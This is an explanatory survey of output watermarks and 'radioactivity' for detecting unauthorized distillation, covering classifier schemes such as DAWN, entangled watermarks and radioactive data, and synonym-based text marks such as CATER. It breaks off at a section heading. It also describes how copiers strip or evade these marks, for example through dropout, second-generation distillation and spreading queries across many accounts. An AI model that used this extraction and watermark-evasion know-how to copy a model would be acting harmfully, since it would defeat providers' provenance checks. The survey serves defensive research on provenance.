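# Output watermarks and radioactivity for detecting unauthorized distillation

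## How a model can be copied through its outputs, and what a watermark would have to prove

An output watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI provider puts into its model's outputs and that someone with the provider's secret key can detect. Text watermarks are usually used to show that a particular model wrote a passage. They may also help the provider detect whether a new model was trained on marked outputs, because such a model can pick up a faint copy of the pattern, which the provider can test for. Researchers call this property radioactivity.

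Providers hope to use output watermarks to detect unauthorized distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is unauthorized when the teacher's provider forbids it in its terms. Whether a watermark can reveal it depends first on what passes from teacher to student through plain text.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes the tokens so far and computes a number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

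$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the sampling temperature. Suppose that after "She poured the", at $T = 1$, the probabilities are 60% for "tea", 30% for "coffee" and 10% for "milk". Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step.

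A provider can put a watermark in that random draw by using the key to bias or steer it. Someone reading a single sentence will not notice that "coffee" was slightly too likely. There is less room for a watermark when the model is nearly certain of the next token, as it often is in arithmetic or code.

### Distillation with and without the probabilities

Distillation began as a way to move what a large network had learned into a smaller one that needed less computation to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained the small network to match the probabilities the large network assigned to every possible answer, which they called soft targets. They used all of the probabilities because those of wrong answers are informative too. For example, a network is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far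 more likely to make that mistake than to label the car a carrot.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that, on a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, which are the probabilities the large network assigned to each digit. Another experiment removed every 3 from the student's training images. After a correction for the student's bias against 3s, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. So a student can learn something from its teacher that no single training example shows.

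In symbols, if the teacher gives token $k$ the probability $q(k \mid x)$ in context $x$, and the student gives it $p(k \mid x)$, training of this kind minimizes

$$-\sum_k q(k \mid x)\,\log p(k \mid x)$$

A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the token $y$ that the provider's software drew, not the $q$ values. The customer can still train on that token by minimizing $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Averaged over many draws from the teacher, this equals the sum above. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) makes the general argument that ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text is distillation with sampled tokens. An image classifier that returns only its top label is a harder case because the label is fixed rather than drawn at random, but a copier can still train on it.

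The averaging is also why a student could inherit a watermark. If the key raises the probability of "coffee" from 30% to 40% after certain words, a student trained on enough of the teacher's text will move towards 40% in those places. Training reproduces the word frequencies in the text, whether they come from the teacher or the watermark.

Copying a model from its text alone works well enough to worry providers. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) had a large translation model translate its training sentences again, kept the best-scoring translation it found for each, and trained a small model on the results. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) compared training students on sampled tokens with training them on full probabilities, using tasks for AI agents.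 The students' normalized scores averaged 84.2% with sampled tokens and 82.0% with full probabilities, so the extra information did not help there.

The method used to copy a model may affect how much of its watermark the copy inherits. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and trained smaller open models on them in two ways. Plain fine-tuning raised a 14-billion-parameter student's score from 50.0 to 50.6, against the teacher's 51.7. An adversarial method, which rewards the student when a second network cannot tell its answers from the teacher's, raised it to 52.1. But the student from plain fine-tuning shared more short word sequences with the teacher. Many text watermarks are carried by such sequences, so a student trained with the adversarial method might inherit less of the mark.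 This is a guess, because Chi and colleagues did not test watermarks.

### What providers allow

Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But providers' terms restrict what customers may do with outputs. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* tells customers that they own what Claude writes for them and may use it to train tools that do not compete with Anthropic's models, such as sentiment classifiers, summarizers and search tools, but not to train general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 bars customers from using output to develop competing models, except to build classifiers and similar models that they neither distribute nor sell, or to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services.

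Anthropic gives commercial and safety reasons for restricting distillation. A customer who trains a rival model on Claude's outputs is using Anthropic's investment against it. The student model may also lack the teacher's safeguards, and Anthropic cannot see how anyone uses the student. The line between permitted and prohibited training is unclear. Anthropic also lists "Using Outputs as training targets for models" among the prohibited uses, and training a summarizer on Claude's summaries seems to fit that description.

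Klaassen (2026) argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that the line between authorized and unauthorized training is unfair, because Washington calls it fair use when US labs train on the world's writing but a malicious attack when Chinese labs train on US outputs. Here, "unauthorized" means only that the provider's terms forbid the training, not that a court would or should enforce those terms.

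### Who knows what

The provider runs the teacher and holds the watermark key. The copier collects the teacher's outputs, perhaps mixes them with other data, and trains a student. The tester, who may be the provider or an outside auditor, examines a suspect model and has to decide whether it was trained on the teacher's outputs.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes this situation with two numbers. The first, $\rho$, is the share of the suspect's fine-tuning data that came from the teacher. The second, $d$, is the share of the outputs in the tester's records that the suspect trained on. If a suspect trains on 100,000 examples, 5,000 of them from the teacher, $\rho$ is 5%. If the provider can narrow its logs only to five million candidate answers, including those 5,000, $d$ is 0.1%.

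Detection is supervised when the tester holds the outputs the suspect may have trained on, and unsupervised otherwise. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of how to infer distillation, considers the supervised case, in which the provider can identify the copier's queries in its logs. Sander and colleagues think the unsupervised case is the most realistic, because a copier can hide behind other people's accounts. Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, some in networks that mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests, which suggests that Sander and colleagues are right about determined copiers.

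The tester's access to the suspect model also varies. With open-model access, the tester can run the model on any text and read its token probabilities, which is possible for any model whose weights are public. With closed-model access, the tester sees only the text the model returns. In the "She poured the" example, the tester can read the 40% probability of "coffee" directly from an open model. A closed model returns only one word per query, so the tester has to estimate the 40% by repeating the query many times. Some commercial services return probabilities along with text, so access to their models falls somewhere in between.

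### How much a test result proves

Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it 100 times and gets 60 heads. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation that the tester tries to rule out, here that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true:

$$\sum_{k=60}^{100} \binom{100}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.028$$

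Suppose a tester calls a coin crooked if it gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses. The false positive rate, which is the share of fair coins wrongly called crooked, is 2.8%. Power is the share of crooked coins the tester catches, and it is about 54% for coins that land heads 60% of the time. More tosses can improve both. With 1,000 tosses and a threshold of 560 heads, the false positive rate falls below 1 in 10,000 and the power for the same crooked coins rises above 99%.

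Many tests for text watermarks count how often a model picks tokens the watermark favours and check whether that exceeds chance. Suppose the key splits the vocabulary into two halves, with a different split for each short run of preceding tokens (the watermark window), and the provider makes the teacher favour one half. A model that never learned the watermark picks from the favoured half about 50% of the time, while a student with a weak trace of it might do so 51% of the time. The tester then needs about 45,000 tokens before the expected surplus reaches a p-value of $10^{-5}$. Sander and colleagues could recognize a watermarked passage from about 100 tokens, but to examine a suspect model they scored 225,000 tokens with open-model access and 600,000 with closed-model access.

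A p-value is not the probability that the suspect is innocent, which also depends on how common copying is. A tester who screens 1,000 innocent models at a false positive rate of 1% will flag about ten of them, and if copiers are rare, most of the flagged models may be innocent. The p-value is also accurate only if the null hypothesis is right, and a null hypothesis that treats tokens as independent coin tosses often is not. Sander and colleagues prompted models with marked text and then scored the answers. When they included watermark windows that already appeared in the prompt, models with no marked training data produced average p-values below $10^{-30}$, which falsely indicated that they had been trained on marked text. When they excluded those windows, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

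### Three questions that are easy to run together

Did the teacher write this text? That is what an ordinary watermark detector addresses, and its input is a passage.

To detect distillation, a test must take a model as input and determine whether it was trained on the teacher's watermarked outputs. The null hypothesis is that the model's developer did not use those outputs. *TextSeal* (2026) presents a watermark meant for detecting both marked passages and models trained on them, but treats these as separate applications with separate tests. Finding the watermark in a passage does not show that the model that returned it was trained on marked text, since the model could have repeated the text from its prompt.

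No watermark test can show that training was unauthorized, because that depends on contracts and conduct. The provider may have given permission, or marked text may have reached the training set by innocent routes. Customers publish what they generate, and another developer collects it from the web. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who used ChatGPT to do the tasks they were hired for. A developer may also have trained on the outputs of a third model that was itself trained on the teacher's outputs. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as a difficulty with real-world models, since the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

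*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, from the legal newsletter legallayer, emphasizes whether the copier knowingly broke terms it had accepted and whether it got around access controls. On that view, an inherited watermark would be only part of the evidence. It could show that the teacher's outputs ended up in the student's training data, but account records and payment details would have to show who took them and under what terms.

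### What a useful mark would need

The methods differ a great deal, but the same four requirements apply to each:

- The student learns the mark. The trace has to survive when the teacher's outputs are a modest part of the training data, and to be strong enough for a tester with realistic access to find.
- The test rarely leads to a wrong accusation. A calculated p-value is a start, but the tester should also run the test on many models that never saw the marked outputs.
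- Legitimate users lose little. Nearly all customers are not copying anything, and they all receive the marked outputs.
- The copier cannot cheaply remove the mark, and nobody without the key can forge it. If outsiders can produce text with a provider's mark, they can plant it in a competitor's training data.

Researchers have often tested the first of these and neglected the others. *Watermark Basins* (2026), which tries to identify students through closed-model access, is more careful than most. It warns of "a verifier that does not know the limits of its own test" and reports results for models that were not distilled from the teacher as well as models that were.

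The requirements also conflict. A stronger tilt is easier for a student to learn, but it distorts the text more for everyone else. Removal may be the hardest problem. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) eliminated inherited marks both by targeted rewriting of the training text and by counteracting the mark while the finished student generated text. The second method took little computation and preserved what the student had learned from the teacher.

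## 2016–2021: marking the predictions of classifiers

The idea of marking a model's outputs to catch copies started with classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed classes, such as photographs into "cat", "dog" and "truck". By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers train classifiers on their servers and query them through an API, an interface that takes an input and returns a prediction. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that a customer could copy such a classifier from its predictions alone. *Watermark Basins* describes distilling today's language models as an extension of that attack.

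Some classifiers were very easy to copy. A logistic regression model multiplies each of its $d$ input features by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$ and reports its confidence as

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \ln\frac{c}{1-c} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

Each answer gives the copier one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns (the weights and the constant), so $d+1$ random queries are normally enough to solve for the model. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and then copied them as an outsider would. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits from Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree from BigML took 4,013 queries, which would have cost roughly 40 cents to $20. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

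A classifier's owner can make copying harder by returning only the predicted class, without the confidence. Tramèr and colleagues then needed up to 100 times as many queries as they did with the confidence, but could still make copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs.

### Why the copy lost the owner's mark

Owners could already mark a neural network by training it on some odd inputs with deliberately wrong labels, for example a handwritten 1 with a small white square in the corner and the label "9". Nobody else's model would call that picture a 9, so an owner could use the response to identify stolen weights. But a copier who trains a student on the model's predictions never sends the model such a picture, so the student usually doesn't learn the response.

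*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo et al., 2020) illustrates this with a tiny network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which lie between 0 and 1 in normal use, and it outputs 1 if their sum exceeds 1. As the owner's mark, it also outputs 1 whenever $x_2=-1$. A student trained on the network's answers to normal inputs learned nearly the same rule for the sum, with weights of 0.96 and 1.08 instead of 1 and 1, but it output 0 at $x_2=-1$.

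The same thing happened on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The owner's model gave the planted answer for nearly all the marked digits, but the student did so for about 0.3% of them. Jia and colleagues found that marked digits activated different and fewer neurons than ordinary ones. *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (Yang, Dang and Chang, 2019) had similarly concluded that distillation loses a mark that is independent of the main task. An owner therefore has to put the mark into the answers that the copier asks for, or tie it to something the student needs to learn.

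### DAWN: wrong answers on purpose

Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, put the mark into the answers. Their method is a form of dynamic response perturbation, which means that software between the model and the customer alters some predictions as it sends them. It works as follows:

1. The software combines each query with a secret key in a hash function. The result is a 256-bit number that looks random but is always the same for the same query.
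2. If the first half of that number falls below a threshold, the software marks the query. The threshold sets the share of queries it marks.
3. For a marked query, the software uses the second half of the number to shuffle the highest class probabilities. A photograph of a cat may come back as "dog", with the confidence that the model had in "cat".
4. The owner keeps a list of each customer's marked queries and the wrong labels returned for them.
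5. If a customer trains a student on the answers, the student memorizes the wrong labels along with the right ones, because large networks can memorize a good many exceptions.
6. To test a suspect model, the tester sends it the queries on a customer's list and counts how often it returns the planted label.

This is supervised detection with closed-model access, since the tester holds the copier's queries and needs only the suspect's answers.

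The ownership test is the coin-toss calculation from the previous section with a different coin. Suppose that there are $m$ classes and $n$ queries on the list, and that an innocent model returns the planted label with probability $1/m$. Its chance of returning at least $k$ planted labels is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-j}$$

For a digit classifier, $m=10$, and Szyller and colleagues used a list of 109 queries. An innocent model should match about 11 of them. They required at least 55 matches, more than half the list, and an innocent model has about a $2\times10^{-26}$ chance of reaching that. If the owner has a million customers and checks the suspect against every list, the chance of any false match is at most a million times larger, or $2\times10^{-20}$, which is within their target of $2^{-64}$ (about $5\times10^{-20}$). Copying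 this classifier takes around 25,600 queries, so the owner has to mark 109 of them, or 0.43%.

These tiny probabilities depend on the assumption that a chance match has probability $1/m$, which Szyller and colleagues made for simplicity. An innocent model may well label a blurred 4 as a 9, and so may a shuffle of the most probable classes, so for such images the chance of a match is higher than one in ten. The test also fails if the owner can choose the list after seeing the suspect, because the owner could pick inputs on which the two models happen to differ. Szyller and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a time-stamped hash of each list in advance.

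DAWN was tested on six classifiers with two methods of copying, one that used mostly synthetic images and one that used 100,000 natural images. The students reproduced between 71% and 100% of the wrong labels DAWN had planted, enough for the test to identify every student as a copy. The wrong labels lowered the copied digit classifier's accuracy from 95% to 79% but had little effect on the other students.

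Honest customers get wrong labels at the same rate as copiers, because the software cannot tell them apart. The rate is about 1 in 235 answers for the digit classifier, and about 1 in 3,700 for a classifier of 256 kinds of object, which takes 100,000 queries to copy. Szyller and colleagues call this negligible, and it has little effect on average accuracy. But a customer who gets one of these wrong labels cannot easily notice it, because it comes with the confidence of a correct prediction and asking again returns the same label. They suggest that DAWN would be hard to defeat in medical imaging, where copiers struggle to obtain enough images, but few customers in that field would accept deliberate errors.

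### Finding or forgetting the wrong labels

A copier who knows about DAWN can try to filter out the wrong labels before training, for example by sending slightly altered versions of each image and discarding the image if the label changes. To counter this, Szyller and colleagues proposed computing the hash from a coarse version of the model's internal features, so that nearly identical images get the same wrong label. In a test on digits with small alterations, more than 85% of the marked queries survived this kind of filtering. Their main experiments did not include this protection and computed the hash from the raw image.

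They also tried a filter that trains a model on all the answers and looks for images that activate its last layer in an unusual way. On average, it removed 67 of 250 wrong labels and 26% of the correct ones, so deleting images at random would have worked about as well. DAWN's wrong labels are scattered among ordinary images and share no pattern for the filter to find.

Discouraging the student from memorizing was more effective. One technique, dropout, switches off random neurons during training. With dropout, a student that classified small photographs returned only 25% of the planted labels, while its accuracy fell from 79% to 77%. Szyller and colleagues object that a copier would need correctly labelled test images to find the right setting. They add that the tester can lower the threshold to 20% with 250 marked queries. By the formula above, an innocent ten-class model passes that threshold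 about 1.7 times in a million. That is good evidence against one named customer, but a search through a million customers' lists would probably produce one or two false matches.

DAWN did worst when the copier used the first student to label new images and trained a second student on those labels. The planted labels that the first student memorized belong to particular images, which are not in the new set. With plenty of natural images, the second student of a traffic-sign classifier was 97.3% accurate, against 98.4% for the original, and returned only 18% of the planted labels. When the copier had few natural images, second students lost 44 to 62 percentage points of accuracy and were useless. Szyller and colleagues accept that DAWN cannot protect a model from a copier with unlimited natural data.

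Splitting the queries among many accounts also helps the copier, because it shortens each account's list. The owner can compensate by returning more wrong labels to everyone. For the 256-class model, compensating for 35 accounts would raise the error rate from 0.027% to almost 1%. Szyller and colleagues expected a few tens of accounts at most, but Anthropic later reported about 24,000 accounts.

### Entangled watermarks

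Jia and colleagues kept the older method's odd inputs but changed how the owner's network represents them. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its representation. Ordinary training puts the 1s with white squares into a cluster of their own, where none of a student's training inputs fall. Jia and colleagues wanted the network to mix their representations with those of genuine 9s.

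They measured mixing with the soft nearest neighbour loss. For $N$ points $x_i$, each in a group $y_i$, it is

$$\text{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

The numerator sums a point's closeness to the others in its own group, and the denominator sums its closeness to all points. The constant $T$ sets how quickly closeness falls off with distance. If the groups form separate clusters, the ratio is near 1 and the loss is near 0. If two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the ratio is about one half and the loss is about 0.69.

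Here one group is the marked 1s and the other is the genuine 9s. On batches that contain marked inputs, the owner trains the network to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \kappa\sum_{l}\text{SNNL}_l$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $l$ runs over the layers and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the mark. Because of the minus sign, training increases the mixing. The network ends up recognizing marked 1s and genuine 9s with many of the same neurons, and a student that learns about 9s from the network's answers picks up part of the planted response as well.

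Jia and colleagues compared this method with the older one on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), Speech Commands (spoken words), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). In the table, the mark's strength is how much more often the student gives the planted answer than an unmarked model does.

| Dataset | Owner's accuracy, older mark | Owner's accuracy, entangled mark | Mark in student, older | Mark in student, entangled |
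|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.5% | 90.3% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper network | 91.6% | 88.3% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Speech Commands | 98.1% | 97.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.4% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.1% | 53.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

Entangling lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by 0.81 percentage points on average and required processing 1.5 to 2 times as much training data. It affects honest users less than DAWN does, because it doesn't deliberately give wrong answers to ordinary queries. However, the mark was much weaker in the harder tasks and varied a lot between runs. On Speech Commands the standard deviation was 22 points, so some students must have inherited little of the mark.

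Fewer than 100 queries to the student were enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence, and about 30 were enough when the mark worked more than 23% of the time. This standard is much looser than DAWN's, since it would wrongly flag one in 20 independently trained models. More queries would allow a stricter test.

Pruning, which deletes neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate, reduced the mark below 20% only after the student had lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy. A copier can instead leave the mark in place and give random answers to suspicious queries. On Fashion-MNIST, one such filter caught 99.9% of the marked inputs but also flagged enough ordinary ones to lower accuracy by 7 percentage points. Jia and colleagues consider that loss too large, but a model that is right more than 80% of the time may still be worth having.

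Later removal methods were more successful. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) reports that entangled marks resist most attacks but are vulnerable to two. One reconstructs the trigger pattern and erases it, and the other makes the network forget it through further training. Defenders have also made stronger marks. In *DeepTracer* (2025), students trained to match the teacher's probabilities gave the planted answer at least 94.5% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

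### Averaging several teachers

In ensemble distillation, the copier sends each query to several models and trains the student on the average of their probabilities. Suppose the copier sends a picture of a dog to four classifiers. One returns DAWN's wrong label, "cat", with 90% probability, and the other three each give "dog" 90%. The average for "dog" is nearly 70%, so the student learns the right label. Students trained on several models also tend to be more accurate than those trained on one.

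Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, found that averaging the outputs of several teachers greatly weakened DAWN's mark. They argued that it would also weaken entangled marks, but did not test them. Their method adds a small wave to the probabilities in every answer, so that the probability of one class rises and falls with a secret function of the input. Averaging the marked teacher's outputs with those of seven unmarked ones shrinks the wave to an eighth of its height but does not change its frequency, so a tester who knows the frequency can still look for it.

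To compare the methods, Charette and colleagues took 110 students, 10 of which had learned from the marked teacher, and ranked them by the strength of the mark. With one or two teachers, the wave and DAWN did about equally well. With four or eight, the wave was clearly better at putting those 10 students at the top, and the marked teacher's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an unmarked one's. About 100 answers were enough to find the wave in a student of one teacher, and about 1,000 in a student of eight. But a ranking doesn't measure how often the method would flag a model that hadn't learned from the marked teacher, and the method needs an API that returns probabilities. Researchers later used similar waves to mark the word probabilities of text generators.

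### Radioactive data

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues coined the term in *Radioactive data* (2020) while working on a different problem: how the owner of an image collection can tell whether someone trained a classifier on it. Their method marks images rather than predictions, so it cannot protect a classifier's API by itself. It later became relevant to image generators, because a student can train on the images they output.

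A typical image classifier turns an image $x$ into a list of $d$ features, $\phi(x)$, multiplies the features by a separate list of weights $w_i$ for each class $i$, and predicts the class with the largest result. The owner picks a secret random direction $u_i$ in feature space for each class and alters the pixels of that class's images so that their features shift towards $u_i$. The changes are too slight for people to see, and all the labels stay correct. Training builds $w_i$ partly from sums of the features of images in class $i$, so if those features lean towards $u_i$, $w_i$ will too.

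The test measures the cosine of the angle between $u_i$ and $w_i$. If the classifier was not trained on the marked images, $u_i$ is a random direction, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 512 features the standard deviation is 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 or more would occur by chance about three times in a million. Sablayrolles and colleagues then combined the p-values of all the classes, so many weak alignments can together provide strong evidence.

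A copier who trains a network from scratch will get different features, so the owner's secret directions can't be compared directly with the new network's weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues solved this by running unmarked images through both networks and fitting a linear map from the new features to the old ones. They could then use the map to translate the new network's weights and compare them with the secret directions.

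Sablayrolles and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 1% of the images marked, a network trained from scratch on random crops of the images, a common practice, gave a p-value of about $10^{-4}$, and its accuracy did not noticeably change. The strength of the evidence depended on the cropping and the type of network. Training on central crops gave a p-value of about 0.2, which is no evidence of marking, and two other types of network gave about $10^{-7}$ and 0.007. To check for false positives, the researchers ran the test on two public models that had not seen the marked images and got p-values of 0.15 and 0.51. These results are reassuring, but two models are far too few to measure a false positive rate.

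All of these tests require the suspect model's weights. A test that used only how well the model predicted the correct labels of marked and unmarked images needed about 20% of the training images to be marked.

The radioactive mark also survived distillation. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a second network on the output probabilities of a network trained on marked images, then tested the second network's weights. The p-value was below 0.001 with 2% of the original images marked and about 0.03 with 1% marked. DAWN's wrong labels mostly disappeared in a second copy, probably because they were exceptions tied to particular images, whereas a radioactive mark shifts the weights the classifier uses for every image in a class.

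These results assume that whoever trains the model does not suspect a mark. Sablayrolles and colleagues thought a copier could probably find the secret directions by analysing the features of the training images, and they left defences against this to later work.

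## 2021–2023: marking generated text through synonyms and probabilities

DAWN watermarks a classifier by returning a few wrong labels. A translation or summary has no single label to falsify, and the customer reads it, so a deliberate error would be easier to notice. But a sentence can usually be worded well in several ways, and the model's owner can embed a watermark in the choice of wording without making the text wrong.

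*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) describes how to copy a commercial translation system by sending it English sentences from sources such as Wikipedia and training a student model on the German translations. It also proposes a defence in which the provider returns alternative translations chosen to mislead the student's training. This made the students worse, but it also made the provider's own translations worse and slower. A watermark helps the owner detect copying but doesn't prevent it.

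Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) introduced the first watermark for machine translation in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*. They wanted to recognize their own system's translations on the web so as not to train on them. Their system produced 100 candidate translations of each sentence, used a secret hash function to turn each candidate into a string of 0s and 1s, and favoured candidates with many 1s. Ordinary text should give about as many 0s as 1s, so a surplus of 1s reveals the watermark. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, they recognized 85% of the marked French text. Watermarking lowered the system's BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match a human translator's, by 0.2 points.

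They also found that hashing single words gave a false positive rate far above 5%, because a common word always gives the same bits and a document repeats it many times. Hashing sequences of three to five words brought the rate close to 5%. The same problem with repetition affects many later tests.

### Replacing words with synonyms

He, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, were the first to design a text watermark for detecting copies. They objected to wrong answers partly on practical grounds: the owner would have to store the wrong answers sent to every customer, and then pay to test a suspect on all of them. Their lexical watermark changes the frequencies of common words instead:

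1. The owner lists the most frequent adjectives in the teacher's training data and finds $M$ rare synonyms for each in WordNet, a dictionary of word relations.
2. A secret hash function chooses one word from each group of $M+1$. The choice is fixed, and may be the original word.
3. Whenever the teacher writes a listed adjective, the software replaces it with the chosen word from that group.
4. To test a suspect model, the tester collects some of its answers and counts the words from all the groups, $n$, and the chosen words among them, $k$.

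The null hypothesis is that an innocent model uses the chosen word with probability $1/(M+1)$. If $X$ is the number of chosen words such a model would produce, the p-value is

$$2\min\{P(X\ge k),\,P(X\le k)\},\qquad X\sim\text{Binomial}\!\left(n,\tfrac{1}{M+1}\right)$$

Suppose the owner has three pairs, great/outstanding, new/novel and good/estimable, and the hash function has chosen the second word of each. These six words appear 40 times in a suspect's translations, and 32 of those occurrences are "outstanding", "novel" or "estimable". With $M=1$, the p-value is about 0.0002, which looks like good evidence of copying.

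With $M=2$, He and colleagues found that students used the chosen words 92% of the time in translations and 91% in summaries. With only 200 test inputs per task, the p-values were below $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-12}$, respectively. The translation test still worked when 10% of the training data was marked. Students trained on marked translations scored 30.1 BLEU, against 30.3 without the mark.

They also tested the 2011 watermark on student models. The single-word version left a detectable trace, but versions based on three-word sequences or whole sentences did not, probably because those patterns are too hard for a student to learn.

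A wrong adjective hardly affects a BLEU score, but readers notice it. The published examples of marked text include "estimable cooperation between pony and guide" and a return on property that is "historically eminent". In one summary, the mark altered a quotation, changing a golfer's remark that his game was not "good enough yet" to "not estimable enough yet". He et al. rightly argue that a judge could understand this evidence without technical training, but a customer could notice it just as easily.

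A more serious flaw is that the test also counts an unusual shortage of chosen words as evidence of copying. In the example above, an innocent model would nearly always write "great", "new" and "good". If it used the chosen words twice in 40, the formula would give a p-value of about $1.5\times10^{-9}$, far lower than the copy's. He and colleagues relied on the hash function to balance this out by choosing the common word in some groups and a rare one in others. This works on average over many keys, but the owner has only one, and a few very common adjectives can dominate the count. More text then makes the imbalance look more significant.

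This probably explains the p-values Sander and colleagues got when they ran the authors' code on unmarked answers: 0.76 for 10 lines of text and 0.16 for 100, but $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for 500 and $8.8\times10^{-13}$ for 1,000. The original experiments used only 200 test inputs, too few to expose the problem.

### CATER: synonyms that depend on grammar

The lexical watermark is also easy for a copier to find. Suppose ordinary English has 500 uses of "great" and 20 of "outstanding" per million words. If the mark replaces every "great" with "outstanding", the teacher's text will have 520 uses of "outstanding" per million words, 26 times the usual number, and none of "great". In *CATER*, He, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared marked text with five million sentences from the web and found that the marked words had changed most in frequency. A copier who finds these words can change them back. He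 and colleagues had also proposed a version that mixes British and American spellings, which a copier can defeat by converting all the text to one spelling system.

CATER chooses between synonyms based on the surrounding grammar. Suppose a teacher model uses "area" and "region" equally often, and half of these uses follow an article and half follow an adjective. Its owner could make it always write "area" after an article and "region" after an adjective. Each word would still make up half of the total, but a student trained on this text would learn the rule, while a model not trained on it would follow the rule only about half the time.

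To find such rules, CATER chooses the marked probabilities $\hat P(w\mid c)$ of each word $w$ in each context $c$ to minimize

$$D\!\left(\sum_c \hat P(w\mid c)P(c),\ \sum_c P(w\mid c)P(c)\right)-\frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_c D\!\left(\hat P(w\mid c),P(w\mid c)\right)$$

where $P$ is the unmarked probability, $D$ is the squared distance between two distributions and $|\mathcal C|$ is the number of contexts. The first term penalizes changes in overall word frequencies, which a copier could notice. The second rewards changes within each context, which the tester needs. He and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and allowed only one word from each group in each context. In the example, the rule for "area" and "region" scores $0-0.005=-0.005$. Always writing "area" scores $0.5-0.005=0.495$, so CATER prefers the rule. Without the second term, the students' p-values stayed above 0.01, like those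 of unmarked models.

The simplest version uses only the part of speech of the preceding word. A third-order version uses those of the two preceding words and the following one, so 36 parts of speech give $36^3=46{,}656$ possible contexts. A copier who knows the method can look for contexts in which only one synonym appears. But most contexts are rare, and a context that occurs once can only show one synonym. In the experiments, these accidental patterns far outnumbered the real rules.

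With the simplest version, detection tests gave p-values below $10^{-7}$ for both translation and summarization when students copied a teacher of the same type. But the mark is weaker than the lexical one in other ways, since more than half of the student's training data had to be marked and p-values for the third-order version were only below $10^{-3}$.

CATER's null hypothesis is better than the fixed $1/(M+1)$ because the owner estimates the innocent rate from the teacher's training data, but an innocent model trained on other text may have a different rate. To prevent owners from using CATER to sue innocent services, He and colleagues advise judges to require a p-value below $10^{-6}$. Most of their own copies would pass as innocent by that standard. In another experiment, they copied stronger, pre-trained teachers with three types of student, and the reported bounds on the p-values ranged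 from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$.

### A wave in the class probabilities

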